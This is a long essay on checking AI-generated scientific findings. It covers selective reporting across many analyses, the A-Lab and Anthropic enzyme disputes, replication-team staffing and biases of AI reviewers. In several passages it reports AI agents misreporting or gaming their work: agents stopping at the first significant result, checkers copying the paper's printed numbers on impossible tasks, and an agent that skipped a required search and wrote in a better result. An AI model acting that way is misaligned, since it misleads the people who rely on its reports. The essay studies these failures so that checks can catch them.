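Suppose an agent runs 1,000 analyses of hospital data, each testing for an effect that does not exist. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look positive by chance, and if the analyses are independent, the number will usually be between 36 and 64. The agent can then write up the best one using real data and correct code, and anyone who reruns that code on the same data will get the same result.

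When an AI agent runs many analyses, its best result can look convincing by chance. Among 1,000 independent analyses with no real effect, there is a 63% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.001. Such a p-value would be impressive from a single analysis, but it is about what chance would produce across 1,000. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of analyses, which gives 0.00005 here, but a replication team can only do this if it knows how many analyses the agent ran.

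Analyses of the same patients are rarely independent. The average is still 50 false positives, but they tend to cluster, so one agent might get almost none and another several hundred. Agreement among many results from one dataset is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Human researchers do this too, as Brodeur noticed with the smoking bans, but few have time to run 1,000 analyses. An agent that keeps trying analyses until one is significant, and then stops, will report selectively even if no one intends to deceive.

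A checker needs the AI agent's full log, with every analysis in order, including the ones that failed. The log also has to cover other runs of the same agent, because a company could run it ten times and hand over a complete record of only the best run. Ding and colleagues describe how the Robot Scientist programme, which automated yeast experiments in the 2000s, logged its hypotheses and their origins in computer-readable form. Zitnik wants AI systems in biomedicine to keep a similar record, linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it.

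If the log is missing, the team can test the reported claim once, on data the agent never saw. A false claim then has only a one-in-20 chance of passing, no matter how many earlier attempts the agent made. This is a good reason to set aside some of the hospital's records before the agent starts work.

### The A-Lab dispute

The best-known case of outsiders disputing an autonomous laboratory's results involves A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

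A-Lab's robots mixed powders, heated them and measured how each product scattered X-rays. Every crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compared the measured peaks with those expected from the target compound and estimated how much of the product was the target. If the estimate was less than half, A-Lab tried another recipe.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the results within days. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others on a re-analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman and colleagues, 2024). They examined 43 claimed products and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the products were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

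The predicted compound might have two metals in fixed alternating positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In the disordered version, the same metals occupy those positions at random. The two have the same overall composition, but the regular arrangement should produce some extra peaks, which are often weak. If those peaks are missing, the powder is probably the disordered version. Software that looks for a good overall match can easily overlook their absence.

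Predictions tend to miss disorder because modeling it takes far more computing than modeling a small, repeating pattern. So A-Lab was looking for compounds listed in a database of calculations, but its furnaces often produced more ordinary ones.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. This defence is partly reasonable, since a robot can follow a recipe perfectly and still make a known compound. But the paper's title described the materials as novel, and the re-analysis mainly concerned that claim.

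Leeman and colleagues worked from the published data and did not need to remake the compounds. They mostly checked the analysis and whether the compounds were new, which is far cheaper than repeating the chemistry. Testing the materials with neutron beams could go further, because neutrons can often distinguish elements with similar numbers of electrons, which X-rays have trouble telling apart. That test needs the original powders or new ones, so funders should require laboratories to keep samples of anything they announce.

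### What Anthropic's agents found

The enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026 raises questions for all five checks. AI agents were looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), describes a search across 1.9 billion protein clusters. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

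One of the systems, array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART), occurs in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. ART consists of an already known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules when a phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

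The function of ART is unknown. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report, whose authors admit they "have not shown that the RT is active", so they had not yet demonstrated even the enzyme's basic chemistry. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, describes a biologist's widely shared objection, endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

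Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute who reviewed the manuscript, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth further study. His view is compatible with the objection, because although CRISPR also began as a strange row of repeats, many such rows will never become useful tools.

### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre told The New York Times that his team in Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them. It had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. He said Anthropic might have trained later models on this material. According to Recul, he does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he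 cannot prove that it did.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This does not contradict Mestre's main claim, because he could have found the repeats first without publishing them. Other biologists may also have known about at least the enzymes. Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes told The New York Times that "Many of us know about these systems", though it is unclear whether he also meant the repeats.

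A literature search could not have settled this, because no search of published papers will find a draft on someone's private account. *总编辑圈点丨人类仅给出高层检索方向，AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes how the agent that found the repeats compared them with known families and searched the literature before passing its result to people. By comparison, only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined reported any method for checking novelty, although the researchers classifying them agreed less often on this question than on which files the developers had released. To learn of an unpublished draft, a team would have to ask the few people who study jumbo phages, which might take an afternoon.

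A neutral biologist could establish who found the repeats first by comparing Mestre's dated files with Anthropic's report. Copies on a university server would be the best evidence, since Anthropic controls the records of the Claude account. Whether Mestre's work reached the model is a separate question, and an outside auditor would have to search the training data to answer it. The auditor could search for "Jumbotron" next to "reverse transcriptase", because hardly anyone else would have written the two together. Finding no match would not rule out every way the work could have reached the model, but it would be much better evidence than the company's word.

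### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report gives a fuller account. The search ran without human intervention, but in a later phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code.

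The announcement may describe the search accurately, but it leaves out human work that came afterward. People also chose which enzymes to look for, which may have mattered a great deal. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such systems are very good at routine work when experts direct them.

The logs could settle much of this. Yoon and colleagues say session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by looking directly at the DNA sequence. To check, an outside team would need the exact prompt and all 949 sessions, not just the successful one. According to the technical report, the whole search used 215.6 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. If the transcripts added up to far fewer, some would be missing. A matching total would not show whether Anthropic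 had run earlier searches and left them out.

The repeats are in the DNA regardless of how many other sequences the agents examined, so the thousands of rejected candidates do not weaken the evidence for the repeats. The rejected candidates do matter for judging the agents. If the other 19 reports led nowhere, people still have to do most of the sorting.

| Claim about ART | Check | What would settle it |
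|---|---|---|
| The repeats lie next to the enzyme's gene | Data | Looking at the original DNA sequences |
| Claude found them with little human help | Analysis | The prompt, all session transcripts and a list of earlier searches |
| The repeats produce short RNAs during infection | Physical result | A second laboratory repeating the infection |
| Nobody had noticed them before | Novelty | Mestre's dated files and interviews with specialists |
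| ART might become a gene-editing tool | Interpretation | Experiments on what the enzyme and the RNAs do |

The most valuable checks for anyone hoping to use ART would be the second infection experiment and a test of whether the enzyme is active. A laboratory could do both without knowing who found the system first.

### Findings that outside laboratories have tested

Laboratories outside the AI companies have tested some biomedical proposals, with mixed results. In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, suggested three targets for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford tested drugs for these targets on miniature livers grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the targets reduced the scarring, but the third approach did not work. The laboratory published the experiments with Google researchers,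 so this was not an independent replication.

The same system also produced a hypothesis that matched unpublished work by José Penadés of Imperial College London. His team had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and had found that they take tails from different phages. The team had already done the experiments, so their results confirmed the hypothesis immediately. It is less clear how new the hypothesis was, because New Scientist reported that Google's system had received a 2023 paper by the same team that already described this DNA taking phage tails. A reader told only that the AI had solved a ten-year problem in two days would have overestimated what it did.

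A larger test came in August 2026, when Anthropic published results on proteins that Claude had designed to attach to particular targets, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs attached to their targets. Claude produced at least one working design for 14 of 15 targets. The firms could not get a usable measurement for a sixteenth target because its molecules clumped together.

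Calculating the 27% success rate requires data on the failed designs as well as the 354 that worked. The rate looks very good against the 10 to 15% that Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives as typical for the field, but success rates depend heavily on the target. The fairest comparison would have human experts design proteins for the same targets and send them to the same laboratory.

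The outside measurements are much stronger evidence than a company's own tests, but the tester, Adaptyv Bio, had a stake in the results. It presents automated laboratories like its own as one of three layers that AI-driven biology needs, so it benefits if AI-designed proteins look promising. An adversarial replication team could address this by sending a sample of the designs to another laboratory under code numbers, mixed with proteins already known to attach or not to attach.

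Even a perfect result in that test would show only that the proteins bind to their targets. A protein can bind tightly without changing what its target does, and one that works in a dish may be useless or harmful in a patient. Showing that any of these designs works as a medicine would still require experiments in cells and animals, followed by clinical trials.

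## Staffing a team with people who can work without AI

An adversarial replication team could hand much of its work to AI systems, which read code and logs far faster than people. Its verdicts would then be only as reliable as those systems, unless some members could tell when a system was wrong. A funder might ask for some of the work to be "unassisted", which could mean two things.

Unassisted expertise is a quality of the person. A rehabilitation doctor who has it could judge the walking study even if every AI system were offline. Having such people on staff protects a team from accepting a plausible wrong answer because nobody knows better.

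The other is a stage of the work in which nobody may use AI. This keeps AI output from steering the attention of capable people. If an AI system lists six problems with the walking study before the doctor has read it, the doctor may spend the day on those six and not think of any others. This stage also produces a separate list of faults to compare with the AI system's.

A team can have expertise without being independent of AI, because experts can follow a tool's suggestions without much thought. Switching off the AI also doesn't give beginners the expertise they lack.

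### An experiment with 103 teams

The best evidence on banning AI from a stage of the work comes from the Institute for Replication. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven events between February and November 2024. They then randomly gave each team one of three sets of rules:

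- Human-only teams could not use any AI tool.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked.
- AI-led teams could not read the article or look at the data and code. They had to give everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, though they could run the code it wrote on their own computers.

Random assignment should have made the groups about equally skilled. The experiment tested a rule about tools, so it provides little evidence about how much expertise a team needs.

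Each team had seven hours to work on one published social science paper. It had to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two new robustness checks. The organisers had already found errors in the papers but had not made them public.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
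| Average time to do so, in minutes | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could in theory change the paper's claim, such as a mistake in the main variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. After adjustment for factors such as skill, software and event, the gap was 1.02 errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74). The differences in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

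No group was good at finding errors. The average team missed 85% of the known errors, and the adjusted differences between the groups imply that human-only teams missed about 78%. Nearly all the human-only teams had reproduced the paper's numbers, so being able to run someone's code did not indicate that a team could find what was wrong with it.

In April 2025, the organisers held six focus groups with 25 of the participants. People from AI-assisted teams described giving ChatGPT small jobs, such as writing routine code and locating files, while they kept control of the reasoning. They also said it had sped up their work, although their teams had been no faster on average than the human-only teams. People from AI-led teams described long debugging sessions and reasoning that ChatGPT had made up, and said they grew tired of writing prompts. All the participants already knew the main results,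 which may have affected what they remembered.

The finding about major errors is weaker than it appears. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group, but each event had only one Stata paper with known errors, so much of the gap may depend on seven papers at most. The counts also depend on how the organisers classified each error. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that human-only teams found more minor errors than AI-assisted teams, while the final version reported the opposite. Both versions reported the gap in major errors.

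It is also unclear why ChatGPT users found fewer major errors. The earlier version suggested that some teams relied on it too much, because teams that used it less had found more errors, but in the final version teams that used it less had found fewer. The human-only teams may instead have tried harder, since many participants cared about replication and knew that the organisers were comparing people with machines.

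Nobody was paid, and every participant became a co-author regardless of how well their team did, so the AI-led teams had little reason to cheat by reading the paper. However, the organisers had no evidence beyond the teams' word that they hadn't read it.

### What applies to the AI of late 2026

The 37% figure is out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, chat models that needed a person to pass files and error messages to and from them. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code fully reproduced 78% of 54 papers with no human help. The study deliberately used papers whose code worked, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but a newer agent would surely do much better than the AI-led teams of 2024.

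AI assistance may also no longer reduce the number of major errors a team finds. A tool can distract a capable person if it finds few major errors, but its output is worth considering if it finds many. The 2024 experiment can't show whether AI-assisted teams would now find fewer major errors than human-only teams, or far more.

Reproducing a result is probably still only weakly linked to finding its errors, because the link was weak even for teams without any AI. A replication team could also repeat the comparison every year with current models and newly found errors, to get its own figures instead of relying on those from 2024.

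### A sealed first pass

A team doesn't have to choose between the two ways of working. It can work without AI first and then with it, as long as nobody can revise the first set of findings after seeing the second. For a data analysis like the walking study, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Two people read the paper, the main code and a sample of the logs separately, for a fixed time such as two days. They can use statistical software and keyword search, on computers that block AI tools.
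2. Each writes down every suspected fault, where it is, how serious it would be, and which parts they did not get to.
3. They seal the lists by depositing them with someone outside the team, who records the time.
4. Other staff examine the same material with AI agents, which must not see the sealed lists, because an agent that has read them may simply repeat them.
5. The team opens the lists, checks every suspected fault by hand, and notes who found it. Nobody can delete an item. If a suspicion was wrong, the record gives the reason.

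Checkers of mathematical proofs could follow the same steps, and could still run Lean during the first pass.

The comparison is useful because people and AI systems seem to notice different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of data analyses and found little overlap. The AI agents caught problems that the human reviewers had missed: data in reverse chronological order, results typed into a report that did not match the code's output, and a model that assumed 365 trading days a year when there are about 252.

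The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many faults remain, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first pass finds 10 real faults in the walking study and the AI pass finds 16. If 8 are on both lists, the AI pass found 80% of the faults that people had found. If it also found 80% of all the faults, there are 16/0.8 = 20 in total, and since the two lists contain 18 different faults, about two remain. In general:

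estimated total = (faults in first pass × faults in AI pass) / faults in both

If only 4 faults were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, with 22 found and 18 still to find. The formula assumes faults that are hard for people to find are no harder than average for the AI system. In practice some faults are hard for both, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

### Planted errors as a test for staff

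A team can find out who can work without AI by giving candidates a study that contains known mistakes and counting how many they catch. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of this kind on 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. According to the abstract, as quoted on the economist Chris Blattman's blog, reviewers found an average of 2.58 (29%) of the nine major errors in the first paper. Reviewing for a journal therefore does not by itself qualify someone for this work.

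Good planted errors are hard to make. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) listed 62 types of error in experimental psychology and planted 100 errors in ten published papers. AI systems found the first set so easily that it was useless as a test. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. Seven errors went undetected by every AI system tested, and all seven were deletions.

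A staff test should include errors like those seven, because a person who catches what AI systems miss adds the most to a team. In the walking study, the tester could delete the sentence saying how nurses decided which patients to get up first. Nothing left in the paper would be false, but a good reader should ask how the nurses decided.

The test also needs enough errors. The table shows how often two candidates would pass, assuming all the errors are equally hard to find.

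| Test | Passes if they usually find 60% of errors | Passes if they usually find 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors, pass mark 3 | 68% | 16% |
| 20 errors, pass mark 10 | 87% | 5% |

With five errors in the test, the team would reject almost a third of the good candidates and accept one in six of those who did about as well as the BMJ's reviewers. Twenty errors spread over several papers give a much fairer result.

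Some of the papers should have no planted errors, as in a test of paid critics, and the team should count false alarms. Counting them takes work, because a complaint that matches no planted error may still be right. Litvak did not measure false alarms, partly because the original papers had faults of their own.

Staff need to be tested more than once. ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on peer review, describes an earlier trial in which trained reviewers found more major errors than untrained ones, but the advantage was no longer apparent six months later. A team could therefore re-test its staff about every six months by slipping a doctored study into the normal queue. Only one outsider would know which study it is, because people may read more carefully when they know they are being tested. The outsider must reveal the planted errors before the team publishes anything, and each doctored study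 can be used only once.

Real errors make even better tests than planted ones, since nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the mistakes scientists make. Brodeur and colleagues used errors they had found but not yet published. A replication team will keep finding new errors, and can use each one as a test until it publishes its report on the affected paper.

### Finding people who can judge a specialised result

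A candidate who passes such a test may still know nothing about jumbo phages. Only a few people could have told Anthropic whether its enzyme finding was new, including the biologist who said he had found it first.

Also, in a field of 30 people, most specialists who can judge a finding have worked with its authors or compete with them. A team can't avoid this entirely, but it can rely less on specialists. A statistician could check most of the walking study's data and code without knowing anything about hips. The team would need a rehabilitation doctor for perhaps two days, to explain how wards decide which patients walk first and how else those patients differ from the rest.

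AI-generated findings may make the shortage worse, because an AI system can work on a hundred narrow topics in a week. A permanent team can't employ an expert in each, so it needs a list of people who have already passed its test and agreed to be available at short notice.

### What replicators gain or lose

Doing replications may hurt a researcher's citation count less than many researchers believe, which matters for careers because universities often look at citations when they hire. *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?* (Coupé, Logchies and Reed, 2024) examined 428 replications in economics and found that only about half had fewer citations than other papers by the same researchers from the same year. Almost all of the replications (97%) had fewer citations than the papers they repeated, but economists usually replicate famous papers, and few of a replicator's other papers would have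 matched those either.

This is mildly encouraging for someone thinking of joining a team. But the comparison covers only published replications, and only researchers who had published something else that year, so it would leave out a junior researcher who spent a year on a replication that no journal would publish. Citations are also a poor proxy for whether replicators get jobs, which is what someone thinking of joining would most like to know.

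Getting published may be the larger obstacle. In SORTEE's *ECR Asks* (2026), an interview from a society for open research in ecology and evolution, the biologist Joel Pick describes a vicious circle in which journals don't publish replications, so funders don't pay for them, universities don't support the people who do them, and journals receive even fewer. A replication team can break this circle for its own staff by paying salaries and publishing every report under the names of the people who did the work.

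Coupé and colleagues also found some evidence that replications are cited more when they do not fully confirm the original. This gives replicators who want citations a slight reason to hope that a finding fails. A team should never let pay or promotion depend on whether the findings it checks replicate.

People who check their colleagues' work may also worry about making enemies, but a failed replication seems to hurt the original researchers less than they might expect. Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, studied 204 replicated economics papers and found no evidence that a negative replication reduced citations to the original. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, 281 published scientists overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a researcher's reputation. Researchers who admitted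 they were wrong harmed their reputations less than those who didn't.

A team could share these findings with authors at the start, which might make some of them more cooperative. Neither study measured how authors later treat the people who checked their work, for example when refereeing their papers or sitting on a hiring committee. The risk of retaliation is greatest for junior researchers in small fields, so a senior colleague should sign the reports most likely to cause anger.

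### Permanent posts, secondments and junior members

Most replicators today are volunteers, and volunteer teams can be unreliable. In *Replication Games*, a participant in the Institute for Replication's events describes withdrawing from a first event because the organisers had assigned them to a team that planned to use unfamiliar software. At a second event, one teammate was very well prepared, one was unprepared, one joined too late to prepare and one never came. Halfway through the day, the team learned that another group a few metres away was working on the same paper. An organiser replied that much of this was true and that the institute depends on whoever signs up.

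This is one person's experience, and the institute has organised dozens of these events, but the explanation in *Replication Games* is convincing. Strangers have little reason to finish an unpaid task when they will probably never work together again. Colleagues in paid posts have more reason to finish because they will still depend on each other the following week.

Permanent posts suit people whose skills apply to almost every check, such as statisticians, programmers, Lean users and project managers. They can keep practising the first pass and take the test regularly, but they may lose touch with research. Secondment, in which a university lends someone to the team for a few months, suits specialists. They arrive with current knowledge and can return to their own work afterwards, but they may then need a grant or a reference from someone whose finding they criticised. A sensible team would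 have a small permanent core and borrow specialists for particular findings.

Junior members need a way to become experts, but AI-assisted teams gave ChatGPT the obvious beginner's tasks, such as writing routine code and finding files. A junior who never does these tasks may not learn to recognise when the result is wrong. The sealed first pass can also serve as training if a junior and a senior colleague read the same study separately, seal their lists and then discuss the differences. Short courses are probably not enough, since the training in the BMJ study had only small effects. Nobody has tested whether months of practice with feedback work better, but a team could find out by re-testing its staff.

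Juniors also need to learn to report their failures. The Institute for Progress notes that students and early-career researchers who can't recreate a well-known result often assume they made a mistake, and move on without telling anyone. A team should require them to log every failed attempt, including those that turn out to be their own fault.

### The case against working without AI

As AI systems improve, a rule against using them may make a check slower and worse. The strongest recent evidence is an experiment in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), in which eight reviewers each had an hour to find 36 errors planted in an AI-written research paper. Four reviewers had the paper and the code but could not use AI, and they found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the research logs and an AI agent to search them, and they found an average of 3.50.

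That is a very large difference in the opposite direction from the 2024 experiment, which used much older AI. But each group had only four people, and the group with the AI agent also had logs, which the other group lacked. An hour is also very little time to read a large body of code by hand. Even so, the result makes it hard to defend banning AI for an entire check.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports the views of experts who compared AI and human reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through the code and finding discrepancies, and one credited an AI reviewer with finding a problem that the human reviewers had missed.

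Some material is also too long for anyone to read. The search in which Claude found the enzyme system used 215.6 million tokens, very roughly 160 million words. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take a person more than five years of full-time work.

The sealed first pass avoids most of this objection because AI agents still examine everything afterwards, but it takes time. The Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 working days on a paper. If a first pass took two of those days, dropping it would let a team check about 18% more papers, and a funder could reasonably prefer that.

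Some team members must be able to notice when the AI tools are wrong. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, the AI agent told one reviewer that the paper contained a numerical error. The reviewer pointed to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim. A reviewer who could not read the figure might have reported an error that did not exist. Asking more AI systems for a second opinion helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine AI judges that was worth only about two independent votes.

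This reply is a good argument for employing people with unassisted expertise, but a weaker one for making them work without AI on every study. The reviewer who corrected the agent was using it at the time. How much unassisted work a team needs depends on what that work finds, which the comparisons of sealed lists will show. Suppose that in 50 studies in a row, the unassisted first pass finds no major fault that the AI pass missed. The true rate of such finds could still be as high as 6% of studies, but the team could reasonably cut back to doing the unassisted pass on a random one in five. It should not stop completely, because its staff would lose practice and nobody would notice if the next AI system began to miss things that the old one had caught.

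## AI checkers and the errors they share with the systems they check

AI systems can already rerun a paper's code, rebuild its analysis and review the finished text. They work fast, and the newest ones catch most of the errors that researchers plant to test them. But AI systems tend to miss the same things, so an AI checker may overlook the errors an AI author made. For the same reason, ten AI checkers provide much less assurance than ten independent reviewers would.

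### From reading the paper to comparing the results

Brodeur and Barbarioli propose that journals run every quantitative paper through four AI agents as soon as the author uploads it:

1. One agent extracts the results from the paper.
2. Another runs the authors' code and checks that it produces those results.
3. Another looks for coding errors and irregular data.
4. The last varies the analysis in reasonable ways to see whether the main results hold.

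The agents then give each part of the analysis a coloured badge. Green means the new output fully matches the paper, amber marks small differences the authors should look at, and red marks errors or gaps serious enough to block publication. Editors and authors decide what to do, and readers can see the test results if the journal publishes the paper.

The walking study could earn a green badge for its 1.5-day figure because the code produces that number. The fourth agent might find a smaller gap after adjusting for patients' fitness, but only if the hospital recorded fitness and the agent identified it as relevant.

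*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* describes a working prototype for the harder job of replicating results without the original code. The program runs a language model, GPT-5.2, in a loop. It reads the paper and the dataset guide, and writes a specification of one table or figure. It then writes and runs code, scores from 0 to 100 how closely the output matches the published version, lists the differences and tries again. It stops at a score of 95 or after 100 attempts.

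The test case was a 1996 sociology paper about the kinds of music people dislike. The program's best scores were 74, 63 and 85 for the three tables and 95 for the figure. Some attempts went badly wrong. One treated Hispanic ethnicity as missing for 93% of respondents, which left 37 people in a model that should have had 756. The best attempts were about as good as the work of two students, who spent 45 hours on the same job. The program's model fees were about $55.

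The loop is better at reconstructing an analysis than at testing it. The program has access to the published numbers and keeps whichever attempt comes closest to them. If the original analysis contains a mistake, an attempt that repeats it gets the highest score. The students reported a similar risk, that they would settle ambiguous choices in whatever way made the numbers fit.

### Replicating a result without seeing it

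In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by hiding the result. They trained an agent called Faraday on a set of tasks called Replica.

Replica consists of 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and on AI for science. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one results figure blacked out, and has an hour and a share of one graphics chip to redo the experiment and draw the figure. Many of the original experiments were far too large for that, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the claim. An AI judge that can see the original figure then scores the attempt on how similar the new figure looks, whether it supports the paper's claim, and whether the agent really ran the experiment, used its computing time well and avoided cheating.

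Faraday is a small model that uses a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as a programming tool. The judge scored Faraday above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the AI-for-science tasks, which it had not. These percentages count wins over other agents, so a funder can't tell from them what share of papers Faraday can replicate.

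The judge also ran on GPT-5.5, so it could easily share blind spots with the tool that wrote Faraday's code. Its rankings agreed with those of human experts at only 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.30, and two runs of the judge at 0.66. Falck and colleagues had picked these tasks because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher.

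Faraday also failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues are confident were sound, so they don't treat its failures as evidence against a paper. A team would need to know how often Faraday fails on sound papers before drawing any conclusion from a failure.

Apparent successes need checking too. In one task, the paper's AI system had improved itself by searching through many versions of its own code. A competing agent skipped the search and wrote in an improved version, which a reader could not have seen from the figure alone.

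### Whether language models beat human reviewers

In *AI Models Show Promise in Automating Scientific Reproducibility Checks*, a writer called Eli reported that language models outperform human reviewers on some measures. This and similar reports are based on *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026). Their figures come from an early version with 76 studies, and the later version has 180, all from the SCORE project.

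Claude Opus 4.7 received each paper, its data and one claim, and wrote its own code to test the claim. It did this five times per study. Holtdirk and colleagues could compare its results for 82 of the studies with those of the human analysts who had done SCORE's robustness checks.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect within 0.05 (Cohen's d) | 40% | 28% |
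| Effect within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

All three rows measure agreement with the published paper. A checker that declared every paper correct without opening the data would score 100% on each, so a higher score is not necessarily better. The human analysts were free to choose any defensible method, and some of their disagreements with the papers may have been justified. Claude's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts'. Holtdirk and colleagues say the comparison does not show that either side is superior, and they recommend language models as a screening tool.

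Claude reached the original conclusion in 80% of all the studies with usable results and came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24%. The 24% figure hardly changed when Claude received only the abstract. Claude seems to have worked mainly from the claim and the data, so its agreement is weak evidence that the paper's method was sound.

Seeing the published results can make AI checkers less reliable. Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents 221 reproduction tasks, including ten that were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the paper, Claude Code answered 93.4% of tasks correctly and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%, and both recognised all ten impossible ones. With the paper, Claude Code recognised only 63.3% of the impossible tasks and Codex 90%. When the agents failed to recognise an impossible task, they tended to give the number printed in the paper.

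A team should give its agent the data and code first, record the output, and only then compare it with the paper. The evidence for this precaution covers only ten tasks, but following it adds almost no work.

### Bias in automated review

A checker that reads the finished text may also respond to how it is written. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to human-written ones. Human judges then compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topics with the largest score gaps, and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Choosing the most extreme pairs makes the disagreement look larger than it would be for typical papers.

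A much bigger study suggests a different explanation, that reviewers who use AI are lenient towards weak papers whoever wrote them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. At one conference, reviewers who used AI rated human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, so they gained more from this leniency. Once Sharma and colleagues accounted for quality, the special favour towards AI-assisted papers disappeared.

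This doesn't help a replication team much, because its job is to catch weak papers. Reviews written entirely by AI did even worse, because their ratings were so close together that they barely separated good papers from bad ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also found that language models gave higher ratings than human reviewers. Phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the model.

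*Style over Substance?* (2026) found that rewording a paper could change an AI review even when the research stayed the same. An author could exploit this deliberately, and an AI author that writes in the style AI reviewers prefer would benefit without trying. A team should therefore ignore an AI system's overall rating and ask it for specific faults, each with a location and a way to confirm it. The team can then test a reported fault directly, for example by correcting a line of code and rerunning it, and the paper's wording won't affect the result.

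### What two checkers can say about the errors they missed

In symbols, the estimate of the total number of errors from two sealed lists is:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

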